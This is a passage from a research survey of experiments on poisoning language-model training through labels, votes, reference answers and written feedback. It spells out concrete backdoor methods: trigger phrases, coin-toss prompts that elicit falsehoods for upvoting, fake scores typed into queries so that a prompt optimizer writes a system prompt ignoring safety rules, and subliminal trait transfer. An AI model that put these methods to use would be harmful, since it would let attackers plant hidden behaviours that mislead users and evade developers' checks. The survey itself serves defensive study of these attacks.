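Without a trigger, the attack was far weaker. Flipping 25% of the labels, even when the attacker chose which ones, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Careless annotators' random mistakes have no trigger, so they are unlikely to make a model harmful in this way, though they can still make it worse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists annotation errors and limited expertise as sources of noise that RLHF is sensitive to even without an attack.

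### One user with prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker is an ordinary chat user who can type prompts and vote answers up or down but cannot write the answers, so the user must first get the model to produce the falsehood. To do this, the user tells the model to flip a coin and reply that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. When the model gives the false reply, the user votes it up.

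The coin toss keeps the model uncertain, which makes each vote more effective. If the model always repeated the falsehood on request, training would change little, and if it never did, the user would have no false reply to vote for. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time, close to the ideal 50%. For the training experiments, the researchers mainly used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from votes on individual replies instead of comparisons between replies.

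The training set had 2,000 items, 200 of them poisoned and the rest ordinary feedback. Before training, Zephyr chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, and in 65% if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the end of each coin-toss prompt. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from about 63% to 60%.

The same method worked on fake financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9%. The rate at which the model chose the false headline rose from 34% to 81%. In another test, the attacker promoted Python code that skips a security check on web connections. The poisoned model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions to ordinary programming tasks.

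Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is because they show the model the falsehood. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering choices, the poisoned models answered as they had before training, even when 2,000 of 5,000 items were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, the models gave the falsehood in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make the model favor it.

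The training algorithm also mattered. When the researchers trained on the same data with DPO, the falsehood appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but KTO produced the falsehood in 51% of multiple-choice answers, more than four times the DPO rate.

A determined user could cast 200 votes in a few days. It is less clear whether those votes would reach training, because the experiment assumes the developer trains on them without removing prompts about coin tosses. The researchers also assembled the votes with a script instead of collecting them from a running chatbot.

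### Poisoning several stages of training

Developers usually train a model in several stages with data from different suppliers, first fine-tuning it on example answers and then training it on preferences. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when attackers corrupt more than one stage. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games."

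In the fine-tuning stage, the attacker replaces refusals with harmful answers to prompts that contain the trigger. Corrupting 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the training data (2%) made the model answer more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues then trained the model on clean preferences, with either DPO or PPO, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero and the backdoor seemed to be gone.

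It was only dormant. A second attack, in which the researchers flipped preference labels on prompts with the same trigger, brought it back. The results for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, show how the two attacks combine under DPO:

| Refusals corrupted in fine-tuning | Labels flipped in DPO | Harmful requests answered when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
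| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare the second and fourth rows as two ways to use a "budget" of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If they used all 42,537 pairs, flipping 1.5% of the labels means changing about 640. The split attack needs about 425 flipped labels and 22 or 23 corrupted refusals, so it takes fewer corrupted items than the 1.5% figure suggests.

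With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Flipping 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect on a policy with clean fine-tuning. Combining the same flips with corrupted refusals produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest Qwen3 model. This is better evidence than Pathmanathan and colleagues' that DPO is the easier target, because the flips here were random for both DPO and PPO.

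The order of the stages matters too. A round of clean DPO between corrupted fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not restore it. When two attackers, unaware of each other, used different triggers, the later attacker's trigger dominated in prompts that contained both.

A developer who tested each of these datasets alone could wrongly conclude that it was harmless, an error Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion". Developers may make the same error with critiques. Fine-tuning on revised answers resembles the first stage in their study, so clean preference training might hide the effects of false critiques without removing them, and a few flipped labels might bring those effects back. None of these experiments tested that combination.

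Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO, reasoning that it usually takes its rewards from a fixed rule, such as checking whether a maths answer is correct, and so has no labels to poison. GRPO loses this protection when developers use it with a rubric or an AI judge.

### Share or absolute number

A developer can dilute an attack by collecting more honest feedback if the attacker must poison a certain share of the data, but not if a certain number of items is enough. The experiments so far give a wide range for both the share and the number.

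| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Poisoned items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Prompts and labels | 212 (0.5%) | Accuracy with trigger falls from 73% to 42.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | Prompts and labels | About 2,100 (5%) | Backdoor appears in the policy |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | Trigger, choice of pairs, labels | About 212 (0.5%) | Harmfulness of 3.42 out of 5 |
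| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | Trigger and labels | About 850 (2%) | Model answers 100% of harmful requests with trigger |
| Kusaka and colleagues, DPO | Choice of pairs, labels | About 8,000 (5%) | Answers 108% longer |
| *LLM Hypnosis*, KTO, invented animal | Prompts and votes | 200 (10%) | Model chooses falsehood 65% of the time |
| *LLM Hypnosis*, KTO, fake news | Prompts and votes | 100 (1%) | Model chooses falsehood 73% of the time |

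In every attack that worked with fewer than 1,000 items, the attacker wrote at least part of the prompt. The attacker who controlled only the labels flipped thousands of them, but was trying to produce a different kind of behaviour.

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, a trigger and several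 hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

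Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on feedback. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model's general abilities were also much the same as after clean fine-tuning. An important limit of the experiment is that the clean data always included exactly as many refusals of harmful requests as there were poisoned examples. All the additional clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which provided no training signal against the backdoor.

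The last row of the table has the same limit. In that experiment, 100 poisoned votes still had an effect among 10,000 ordinary ones, but the ordinary votes came from a general dataset and were unlikely to concern the false headline. The researchers suggest that the ordinary votes failed to cancel the attack because they were mostly unrelated to it.

Theory suggests that the share matters when honest labels do oppose the attack. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who wants DPO to produce one particular policy. For a simplified type of model, they proved that each flipped label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, and that the number of flips must be at least

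$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the constant from the DPO formula, and $g^\dagger$ is the gradient that the honest dataset would produce if the model already followed the attacker's policy. This gradient measures how strongly honest labels would pull the model away from that policy. Because it is a sum over all labels, ten times as many honest labels of the same kind would make it about ten times as large, and the attacker would need about ten times as many flips. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new pairs must likewise add them in proportion to the size of the dataset.

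These results are compatible with the 250-document finding. Honest data contains no examples with a secret trigger, so adding more of it does not counteract a backdoor. The same is true of an invented animal that no honest user asks about. If an attacker instead wants the model to prefer one popular phone over another, thousands of honest users may vote on the same question, and the attacker has to outweigh them. Success then depends on the attacker's share of the feedback on that subject, which can be large even when their share of the whole dataset is tiny.

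Rando and Tramèr, however, thought the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples, even for a backdoor. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran PPO on it twice, the policy saw more poisoned prompts than in one run at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. This is weak evidence, because repeating prompts is not the same as adding new ones, and they did not vary the amount of clean data separately.

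### From pretraining to feedback

The figure of 250 may not apply directly to feedback. In pretraining, the attacker writes the exact text that the model learns to predict, but an attacker who poisons labels doesn't have that control. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also offers some protection, since Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models were easier to poison when the penalty was weaker.

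Later training can also undo an attack. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In its summary of the project, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Learning to write gibberish is much easier than learning to recommend a product convincingly.

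If the figure did apply to critiques, four to seven annotators with the average workload in HelpSteer3 could write the 250 needed. But every small backdoor attack described here required a trigger in the prompt, and most of those annotators could not insert one.

### What label experiments leave open about text

None of these experiments compares a false label with a false critique of the same answer. Percentages of poisoned labels and poisoned critiques would be hard to compare, because a label records a single choice, whereas a critique can make several false claims. A fair test would give simulated attackers the same prompts and answers, let some corrupt only labels and others only critiques, and compare the damage when both groups corrupt the same number of tasks.

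Label experiments also cannot measure how readily a model accepts written claims as true, which determines how much a false complaint can change the model in self-distillation. They don't test whether a persuasive explanation makes a falsehood spread to related questions either, because their labels come without explanations.

*LLM Hypnosis* comes closest to a comparison. In one version of the experiment, the attacker could put false answers about wags straight into the training data and label them as good, with no coin toss. As before, 200 of the 2,000 items were poisoned. The model then repeated the falsehood in 93% of open answers, whereas the coin-toss attack with the same number of poisoned items had no effect on open answers. Controlling the text of the answer therefore had a far greater effect than voting alone. An annotator has some of that control when a model faithfully turns their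 critique into a revised answer.

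## Experiments that poison or corrupt written feedback

Few researchers have tested poisoned written feedback. The closest experiments corrupt the reference answer an AI critic works from, the score a model reads before it writes advice, or a numerical score that researchers call a critique. None of them uses critiques written by people. In most of these experiments, the feedback changes the system's later behavior without changing the model's weights. A second language model reads the feedback and rewrites a text, such as a system prompt, that the first model receives before every task, so a false rule ends up in a document that anyone can read.

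### Poisoned reference answers

In the fullest of these experiments, *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) attacked SkillOpt, a system that maintains a "skill", a document of written advice placed before each task. In every round, a model attempts 40 training tasks and SkillOpt compares its answers with reference answers. A language model called the "Analyst" then reads the results and proposes edits to the skill. SkillOpt merges and ranks the edits and puts the best few into a candidate skill, which replaces the current one only if it scores higher on separate validation questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna both attempted the tasks and served as the Analyst, and its weights never changed.

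The attacker in this experiment supplies questions and reference answers but cannot directly alter the Analyst or its critiques. The Analyst is like an honest annotator marking answers against a false answer key.

The main test used quiz questions accompanied by search results. Koh and colleagues put the tag "[ZEPHYR-17]" in front of 120 of the 400 training questions (30%) and replaced their reference answers with "ZEPHYR VERIFIED". For example, "Tom Clancy" now counted as a wrong answer to a question about whom a magazine had called the king of the techno-thriller. They left the validation questions unaltered. In each of the three runs, which used different samples of questions, the final skill made the model answer "ZEPHYR VERIFIED" to all 200 new questions with the tag and to none of the 200 without it.

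The attack barely reduced accuracy. In the one run that had a clean counterpart, the poisoned skill answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly and the clean skill answered 171. On a separate test, the score rose from 156 with the starting skill to 174 with the poisoned one, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that training had worked.

The reference answers gave no reason for the strange phrase, but the Analyst and SkillOpt's other editing steps invented one. The final skills describe the tag as a "verification" marker and cite a "benchmark convention". One instructs the model to "never solve the embedded clue, even when its answer is obvious". A critic that nobody has tampered with can therefore give fluent, confident and false advice when the answer key is corrupted.

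The wording of that advice determined which tags triggered the backdoor. The attacker used the same tag and answer in all three runs but could not control the wording. One run produced a nearly literal rule, which fired on "[ZEPHYR-17]" and almost never on the similar tags "[ZEPHYR-22]" and "[ZEPHYR-99]". Another produced a rule for every ZEPHYR tag, which fired on all three. The third run fell in between, with the backdoor firing 106 and 131 times out of 200 on the two similar tags.

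A phrase that matched its trigger also survived better than an arbitrary one. When the researchers paired the same tag with the unrelated answer "ORCHID-729", the skills usually kept some advice about the tag but lost the answer. The answer reached a final skill only in a run where the attacker had also poisoned some validation questions, and in that run it worked on all 200 questions.

### How a false rule passes validation

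Clean validation questions should give a backdoor no help, since none of them contains the trigger. In SkillOpt the rule can still get through, because the system accepts or rejects a whole candidate skill at once. Koh and colleagues demonstrated this with a planted rule and a useful edit about how to phrase short answers. They tested them on 40 questions that the model had answered inconsistently:

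| Added to the skill | Average validation score | Times accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.170 | 3 |
| Planted rule | 0.170 | 3 |
| Useful edit | 0.373 | 10 |
| Both | 0.378 | 10 |

The planted rule got in along with the useful edit. A written critique can work the same way by combining three sound complaints with one false one. If a developer keeps or discards the revised answer as a whole, the sound complaints can improve it enough that the developer keeps it despite the change prompted by the false one.

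Poisoning the validation questions as well helps an attacker more directly. When 10 of the 100 training questions were poisoned but the validation questions were clean, the exact rule appeared in several candidate skills, but none of them won. When 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation questions were also poisoned, a candidate with the rule won every time, though each setting had only one run. In the run with 10, the winning candidate scored 77, with points from all 10 poisoned questions and 67 of the 90 clean ones. The skill it replaced scored 70, probably all from clean questions, because it had no rule for the poisoned ones. The poisoned questions therefore probably made SkillOpt choose a skill that was slightly worse on clean questions.

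A handful of poisoned answers can be enough to produce a working rule. In one run, 5 among 50 questions did so, while 20 among 200 failed in another. Every run with at least 20% poisoned answers succeeded, and below that level the outcome seemed to depend on chance. The attacks on weights needed hundreds of poisoned items. A plausible reason is that training on labels adjusts weights a little at a time, whereas a language model that finds a pattern in five examples can write it down as a rule that applies in full from then on.

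### Why the attack failed on spreadsheets

The same attack failed on spreadsheet-editing tasks. Koh and colleagues added a tag to 20 of 80 training tasks and changed the reference files so that cell C2 had to contain "COBALT VERIFIED", while the model still had to complete the original task. After training, the model did not write the phrase in any of 120 new tasks with the tag, and no final skill contained the exact rule. The rule did not appear in a final skill even when they also poisoned a quarter of the validation tasks.

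The Analyst had all the information it needed, because the tag, the phrase and the cell appeared in all 144 groups of results that included a poisoned task. Two later steps stopped the attack.

One obstacle was the Analyst's instructions, which required general advice and prohibited hardcoding file paths, cell addresses or expected values. Because the rule consists of exactly these details, the Analyst turned the pattern into vague advice about markers. The researchers took three groups of results for which the Analyst had not written the exact rule, and changed only that instruction to allow exact values if they recurred across several files. The Analyst then wrote the exact rule for all three groups.

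The ranking of edits was the other obstacle. SkillOpt allowed four edits per round at the start and two later on, and its ranking favoured general principles over specific ones. In two of the three runs with the changed instruction, the Analyst proposed the exact rule in all eight rounds, and the ranking removed it whenever it reached that step. In the remaining run, SkillOpt had so few edits that it skipped the ranking, and the rule entered the skill. The rule then worked in 32 of 40 tasks with the tag, and in 21 of those 32 the model also completed the original task.

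Neither step was meant as a defence, and both would remove honest advice too. A company might have a good reason to put a total in cell C2 of every invoice, and either step could remove an accurate critique that mentioned it. NVIDIA's method of extracting short principles from HelpSteer3's critiques probably has a similar effect. It may filter out a complaint about one hotel but could still preserve a slant towards a certain style.

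The failure may have had causes other than the spreadsheet task. The spreadsheet runs had only eight rounds of updates, compared with 40 in the quiz runs. They also lacked the quiz runs' "slow update", a step that rewrites a protected part of the skill after each pass through the data. In two of the three successful attacks, this step wrote the rule into its final place.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) later attacked spreadsheet tasks successfully. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, they contributed 20 poisoned tasks to four systems that learn written skills, including SkillOpt. With Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model, the unwanted behaviour appeared in an average of 79.6% of tasks with the trigger. On spreadsheet tasks, the rate ranged from 59% to 100%, depending on the system. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about one percentage point. They also tested an earlier attack called TBA,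 which had succeeded 0 times out of 120 on spreadsheets in the study by Koh and colleagues. Against SkillOpt, it worked in 97.3% of spreadsheet tasks with the trigger.

However, these attacks are less like a false critique. The attacker described the unwanted behaviour in the tasks' instructions, and the reference answers in the main experiment were correct. In a variant that also used wrong reference answers, Kimi-K2.5 got 80% of the questions wrong with the trigger that it had answered correctly without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 54% wrong.

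### Manipulated scores and manipulated queries

An attacker might corrupt the feedback or the questions that lead to it. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared these two attacks on TextGrad, a program that improves system prompts. In TextGrad, a language model reads an answer and its evaluation, writes advice on improving the answer, and then rewrites the system prompt to follow that advice. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, again with fixed weights, and the first prompt told it only to be a helpful assistant.

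The researchers ran 50 rounds of optimisation on harmful requests and then tested the resulting prompts on 300 others. The model initially answered 7–8% of harmful requests. The researchers reported the largest increase over that share in any round, which assumes that the developer stops optimising at the worst round.

| What the attacker controls | Score the developer uses | Rise in harmful requests answered (points) |
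|---|---|---|
| Queries | Helpfulness | −2 |
| Queries | Correctness | 18 |
| Queries | A second helpfulness model | 16 |
| Queries and all scores | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 48 |
| Queries containing fake scores | Helpfulness | 23 |
| Queries containing fake scores | Correctness | 48 |
| Fake scores, with only 10% of queries from the harmful set | Helpfulness | 10 |

Harmful queries alone did no damage when the developer used the ordinary helpfulness score. After the first batch, the optimizer added advice to refuse such requests. When the researchers replaced that score with a measure of harmfulness but still told the optimizer to improve helpfulness, harmful answers rose by 48 points. With a different optimizer, Trace, they rose by 45.

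Zhao and colleagues conclude that these systems are much more vulnerable through feedback than through queries. The difference is 50 points when the developer scores responses for helpfulness, but 30 when the developer scores them for correctness, which reflects safety less. The comparison also favours the feedback attacker, who controls both the queries and every score, whereas a dishonest annotator would control only a small part of the feedback.

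The attack with fake scores is closer to what an ordinary user could do. The attacker has no access to the real scores and types an invented one into the query, formatted to look like part of the system. The optimizer processed these fake scores as genuine feedback. When the developer used the correctness score, the attack did as much damage as full control of the scores.

The corrupted signal in this experiment was a number, not a written critique, but the optimizer turned it into text, including a system prompt instructing the model to ignore its safety rules. A label that enters a training formula directly can only shift probability between answers. Labels are much less safe than they seem in a system where a language model reads them first, because that model can guess what they reward and write an instruction that covers every future request.

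### Wrong feedback that does no harm, or helps

All these attacks had a pattern that a language model could put into words, and wrong feedback without such a pattern seems to have far less effect. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a prompt optimizer wrong reference answers for every training question. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. For the science questions, they always marked the option after the right one as correct. For arithmetic, they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the true answer.

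Falsifying the reference answers did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the three subjects. When the optimizer adopted every new prompt without testing it, 30 runs per setting gave a 79% chance of detecting a large effect in each comparison. When it kept only prompts that did better on validation questions, there were five runs per setting and the chance was 12%, so even a large loss could have gone unnoticed. Even after 100 rounds, the optimizer had not learned to reproduce the wrong answers. Leaving the reference answers out did more damage than falsifying them, and it significantly lowered accuracy in the logic puzzles.

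Melcer and colleagues suggest that these optimizers mostly learn general habits, such as how to format an answer or how long to reason, and seldom learn anything from a single question. If so, it matters little whether the reference answers are true. This helps reconcile their results with the ZEPHYR attack, where only 30% of the reference answers were wrong but the attacker gained complete control over tagged questions. Those wrong answers were all the same and shared a visible tag, so one sentence could explain them, which isn't possible in any useful way for random errors. Careless annotators may therefore do little harm to a text optimizer unless they all make the same mistake.

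In one case from the same study, false feedback improved a prompt. The logic puzzles describe people who either lie or tell the truth, and the model has to decide who is truthful. If the clues don't settle this for a person, the right answer for that person is "unknown". In one run, an AI critic evaluated the answers without seeing the reference answers. The model had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle, and the critic declared that all three told the truth, although the clues did not settle whether one of them did.

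The error then grew at each step. The next piece of feedback stated that such puzzles always have definite answers. The final prompt repeated this in capital letters and told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely. The claim was false, but the instruction raised accuracy because the model answered "unknown" too often and was usually wrong when it did. When the researchers tested the prompt section by section, this section clearly affected the score. Runs with accurate feedback usually produced milder advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up, and the model often ignored it.

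The researchers examined this run because its prompt had done unusually well, so it doesn't show how often false feedback helps. It does show that developers who validate only by test accuracy will keep a false statement if it raises the score. The model will then repeat that statement to users whose puzzles have no answer.

### How readily models accept criticism

The false claim about the puzzles spread because each model in the chain accepted what the previous one had written. How easily models give in to criticism also matters when they are trained on critiques, because self-distillation turns a model's reaction to feedback directly into weight changes.

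Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tested whether six models would correct their wrong answers after feedback, with their weights kept fixed. They gave the models 1,360 problems about cause and effect, where a typical error is mistaking a correlation for a cause. When a model answered wrongly, they either told it only that the answer was wrong or criticised its reasoning, for example by pointing out a common cause it had overlooked.

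GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its errors when told only that it was wrong, and 91% after a critique of its reasoning. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 25% and 78%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected about 90% of their errors when told only that they were wrong, and critiques raised this by 2 to 6 percentage points.

This test may overstate how good the compliant models are. Every initial answer was wrong, so giving way was always right. On a yes-or-no question, a model that reversed itself whenever anyone objected would correct all its errors but also spoil all its right answers. Chang and Geng report a sign of this problem, finding that critiques in an authoritative tone did more harm than good to GPT-3.5 and Gemini but helped stronger models.

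An attacker would need different approaches for the two groups of models. "That's wrong" might be enough to sway a compliant model, so a careless user who complains about a correct answer could teach it something false. With GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5.2, the attacker would need an argument. The study does not show how well a false argument would work, because its critiques were sound and some drew on information from the benchmark itself. Someone who attacks a correct answer has to make a bad argument look good, which should be harder. The results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that detailed critiques sway models far more than a bare verdict does.

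### Random errors in marks that change weights

The experiments so far changed only the text around a model, and there is less evidence from systems that change its weights. One of the clearest tests of careless error in such systems uses numbers, which its designers call critiques. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve problems by asking questions. In one task, the model works out a user's hidden preferences by asking the user to compare items, and in another it troubleshoots a fault. When rewarded only for the final result, the models often learned to ask uninformative questions.

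To correct this, the researchers marked each question +1 if it brought out new information and −1 if it did not. A similar mark can record whether the model made good use of the reply. Training then shifts credit within a conversation from the steps marked −1 to those marked +1, without changing the final reward. To imitate unreliable critics, the researchers reversed a random share of the marks. The table gives percentage success rates for Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

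| Marks reversed | Hidden preferences | Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| No marks used | 18.3 | 21.3 |
| 0% | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |

Noisy marks were still better than none in every case. But the preference results are too erratic to support a precise estimate, since reversing 10% of the marks did more damage than reversing 20%.

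Theory gives a steadier guide. Zou and colleagues proved that, for a small training step, the marks improve the model's choice of questions by

$$\eta\,W\,(2\,\mathrm{Acc}-1)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $W$ is a positive number and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of marks that are right, weighted by how much each one matters. If all the original marks are right and chance reverses a share $\alpha$ of them, the benefit shrinks by a factor of $1-2\alpha$. Reversing 20% of the marks then leaves about 60% of the benefit, and reversing half leaves none. The troubleshooting results roughly follow this pattern and end at 23.3, close to the 21.3 without marks. The preference task still scored 30.3 with half the marks reversed, when they should have carried no information at all, so differences of ten points or more there may be due to chance.

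Under the formula, malicious annotators have a different effect from careless ones. Pure guessing brings $\mathrm{Acc}$ down to one half, where the marks have no effect. Below one half, the marks make the model worse at choosing questions, but this only happens if annotators deliberately reverse their marks or share a misconception. Because the accuracy is weighted, an attacker who lied only about the steps that matter most could push it below one half by falsifying fewer than half of the marks.

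Zou and colleagues found that corrupted marks did more harm when the marks were added to the reward than when they were used to reweight it. A model trained with added marks can raise its reward by collecting positive marks that have little to do with solving the task. Reweighting prevents this by fixing the total credit in each conversation. It also needs at least one mark of each kind, so a lazy annotator who approved of every step would have no effect.

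This experiment does not test whether a model believes a false statement, because a mark of −1 contains no claim. It has no equivalent of an annotator who gives a plausible but wrong explanation of why a question was useless.

### How many replies it takes to change a model

The self-distillation experiments of Kleine Buening and colleagues are closer to real critiques because they change weights and use feedback written in ordinary sentences. None of the feedback was hostile, but the results indicate roughly how much text it takes to change a model's behaviour.

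In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who preferred short, casual answers that a beginner could understand. Another Qwen model wrote the user's replies, which reflected these preferences, and later judged whether the trained model's summaries suited the user better than the original model's. The trained model won more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. These results matched or beat those of the original model when its prompt fully described the user's tastes.

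Fifty replies is a small number, but they made up all the training data. Mixed with 50,000 replies from other people, they would be about 0.1% of the data, and the experiment doesn't show what effect they would have then. The result is most relevant to a model that adapts to a single user or a small group, where one person can supply most of the feedback. Style is also easy to change because the user can comment on it after nearly every answer, while a false claim about one hotel would come up far less often.

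After 250 exchanges, the researchers reversed the user's preference to favor detailed, professional answers, and the model soon switched to that style. If this holds for other traits, honest users can undo an attack by objecting to its effects, but attackers can undo honest training just as quickly.

In another experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 exchanges for each, and the earlier ones stayed strong while it learned the later ones. A planted habit that doesn't conflict with later users' requests might last in the same way, much as backdoors in the label experiments remained despite additional clean data.

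Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested ordinary, messy feedback. Their main training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat's conversations in which users complained, corrected the model or asked for changes. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of WildChat conversations chosen at random:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
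|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Random conversations brought smaller gains and a slight loss in maths and coding. Careless and irrelevant replies did little harm, as expected, because with this method an unrelated reply barely changes the model's predictions. A change of subject sometimes acted as weak approval of the model's last answer, so users who notice an error and move on without mentioning it could slightly reinforce it.

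These tests measure general ability, so they would probably miss a planted belief about one company. Selecting conversations for useful feedback could even help an attacker. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a planted complaint, and the filter keeps it because it is a clear, relevant correction. If the filter keeps only 3% of the others, about 30 honest conversations remain, and the attacker's share rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

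Models that understood feedback better also learned more from it. The gains were modest for two versions of Olmo 3, an open model. Kleine Buening and colleagues believe the method works best when the model can interpret users' replies reliably, but that ability doesn't protect it from false feedback that is well written. They warn that users could exploit continual personalisation to steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time, but they did not test the method with hostile users.

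## Experiments on hidden influence from AI judges and critics

An AI judge or critic may have a bias its developers do not know about, or a defect an attacker planted. Reviewers can find some of these problems by reading what it writes. But since 2025 researchers have found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that shows no readable sign of it, an effect known as subliminal learning or subliminal transfer. They have demonstrated it with text, preference labels and bare scores, though often with artificial data and small models.

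### Numbers that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the procedure in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Researchers give one model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves owls. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random-looking numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and is never shown the system prompt, yet after training it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

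Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a mathematical reason why numbers can carry a preference. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's system prompt and $x$ a request for numbers. If someone tried to account for the teacher's numbers by giving the base model some other prompt $s$, the average training loss would be

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*))\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\big]$$

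The first term measures how random the teacher's replies are and does not depend on $s$. The second term is zero only if $s$ leads to exactly the same predictions as $s^*$, and under mild conditions no other prompt does. The sentence about owls therefore fits the numbers better than any other prompt. The student does not have this prompt, so it can fit the numbers only by changing its weights. One way to do so is to learn to behave as if the prompt were there.

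The shared base model matters because the link between owls and particular numbers is specific to one network's weights. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

Even with a shared base model, the effect is unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) repeated the procedure on four models, and only Qwen2.5-7B picked up the teacher's preferences to a meaningful degree. Transfer became much more reliable when they replaced the system prompt with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the teacher's internal activations. This also let them transfer whole statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Training raised the probability that the students gave such statements, but it remained low.

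The training method also makes a large difference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference with far more data, and Morgulis and Hewitt achieved it with steered teachers, so LoRA is not essential. Nief and colleagues also found that the preference faded or disappeared when they tested the student with a different system prompt from the one used in training, a weakness that is harder to dismiss.

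### Ordinary answers as carriers

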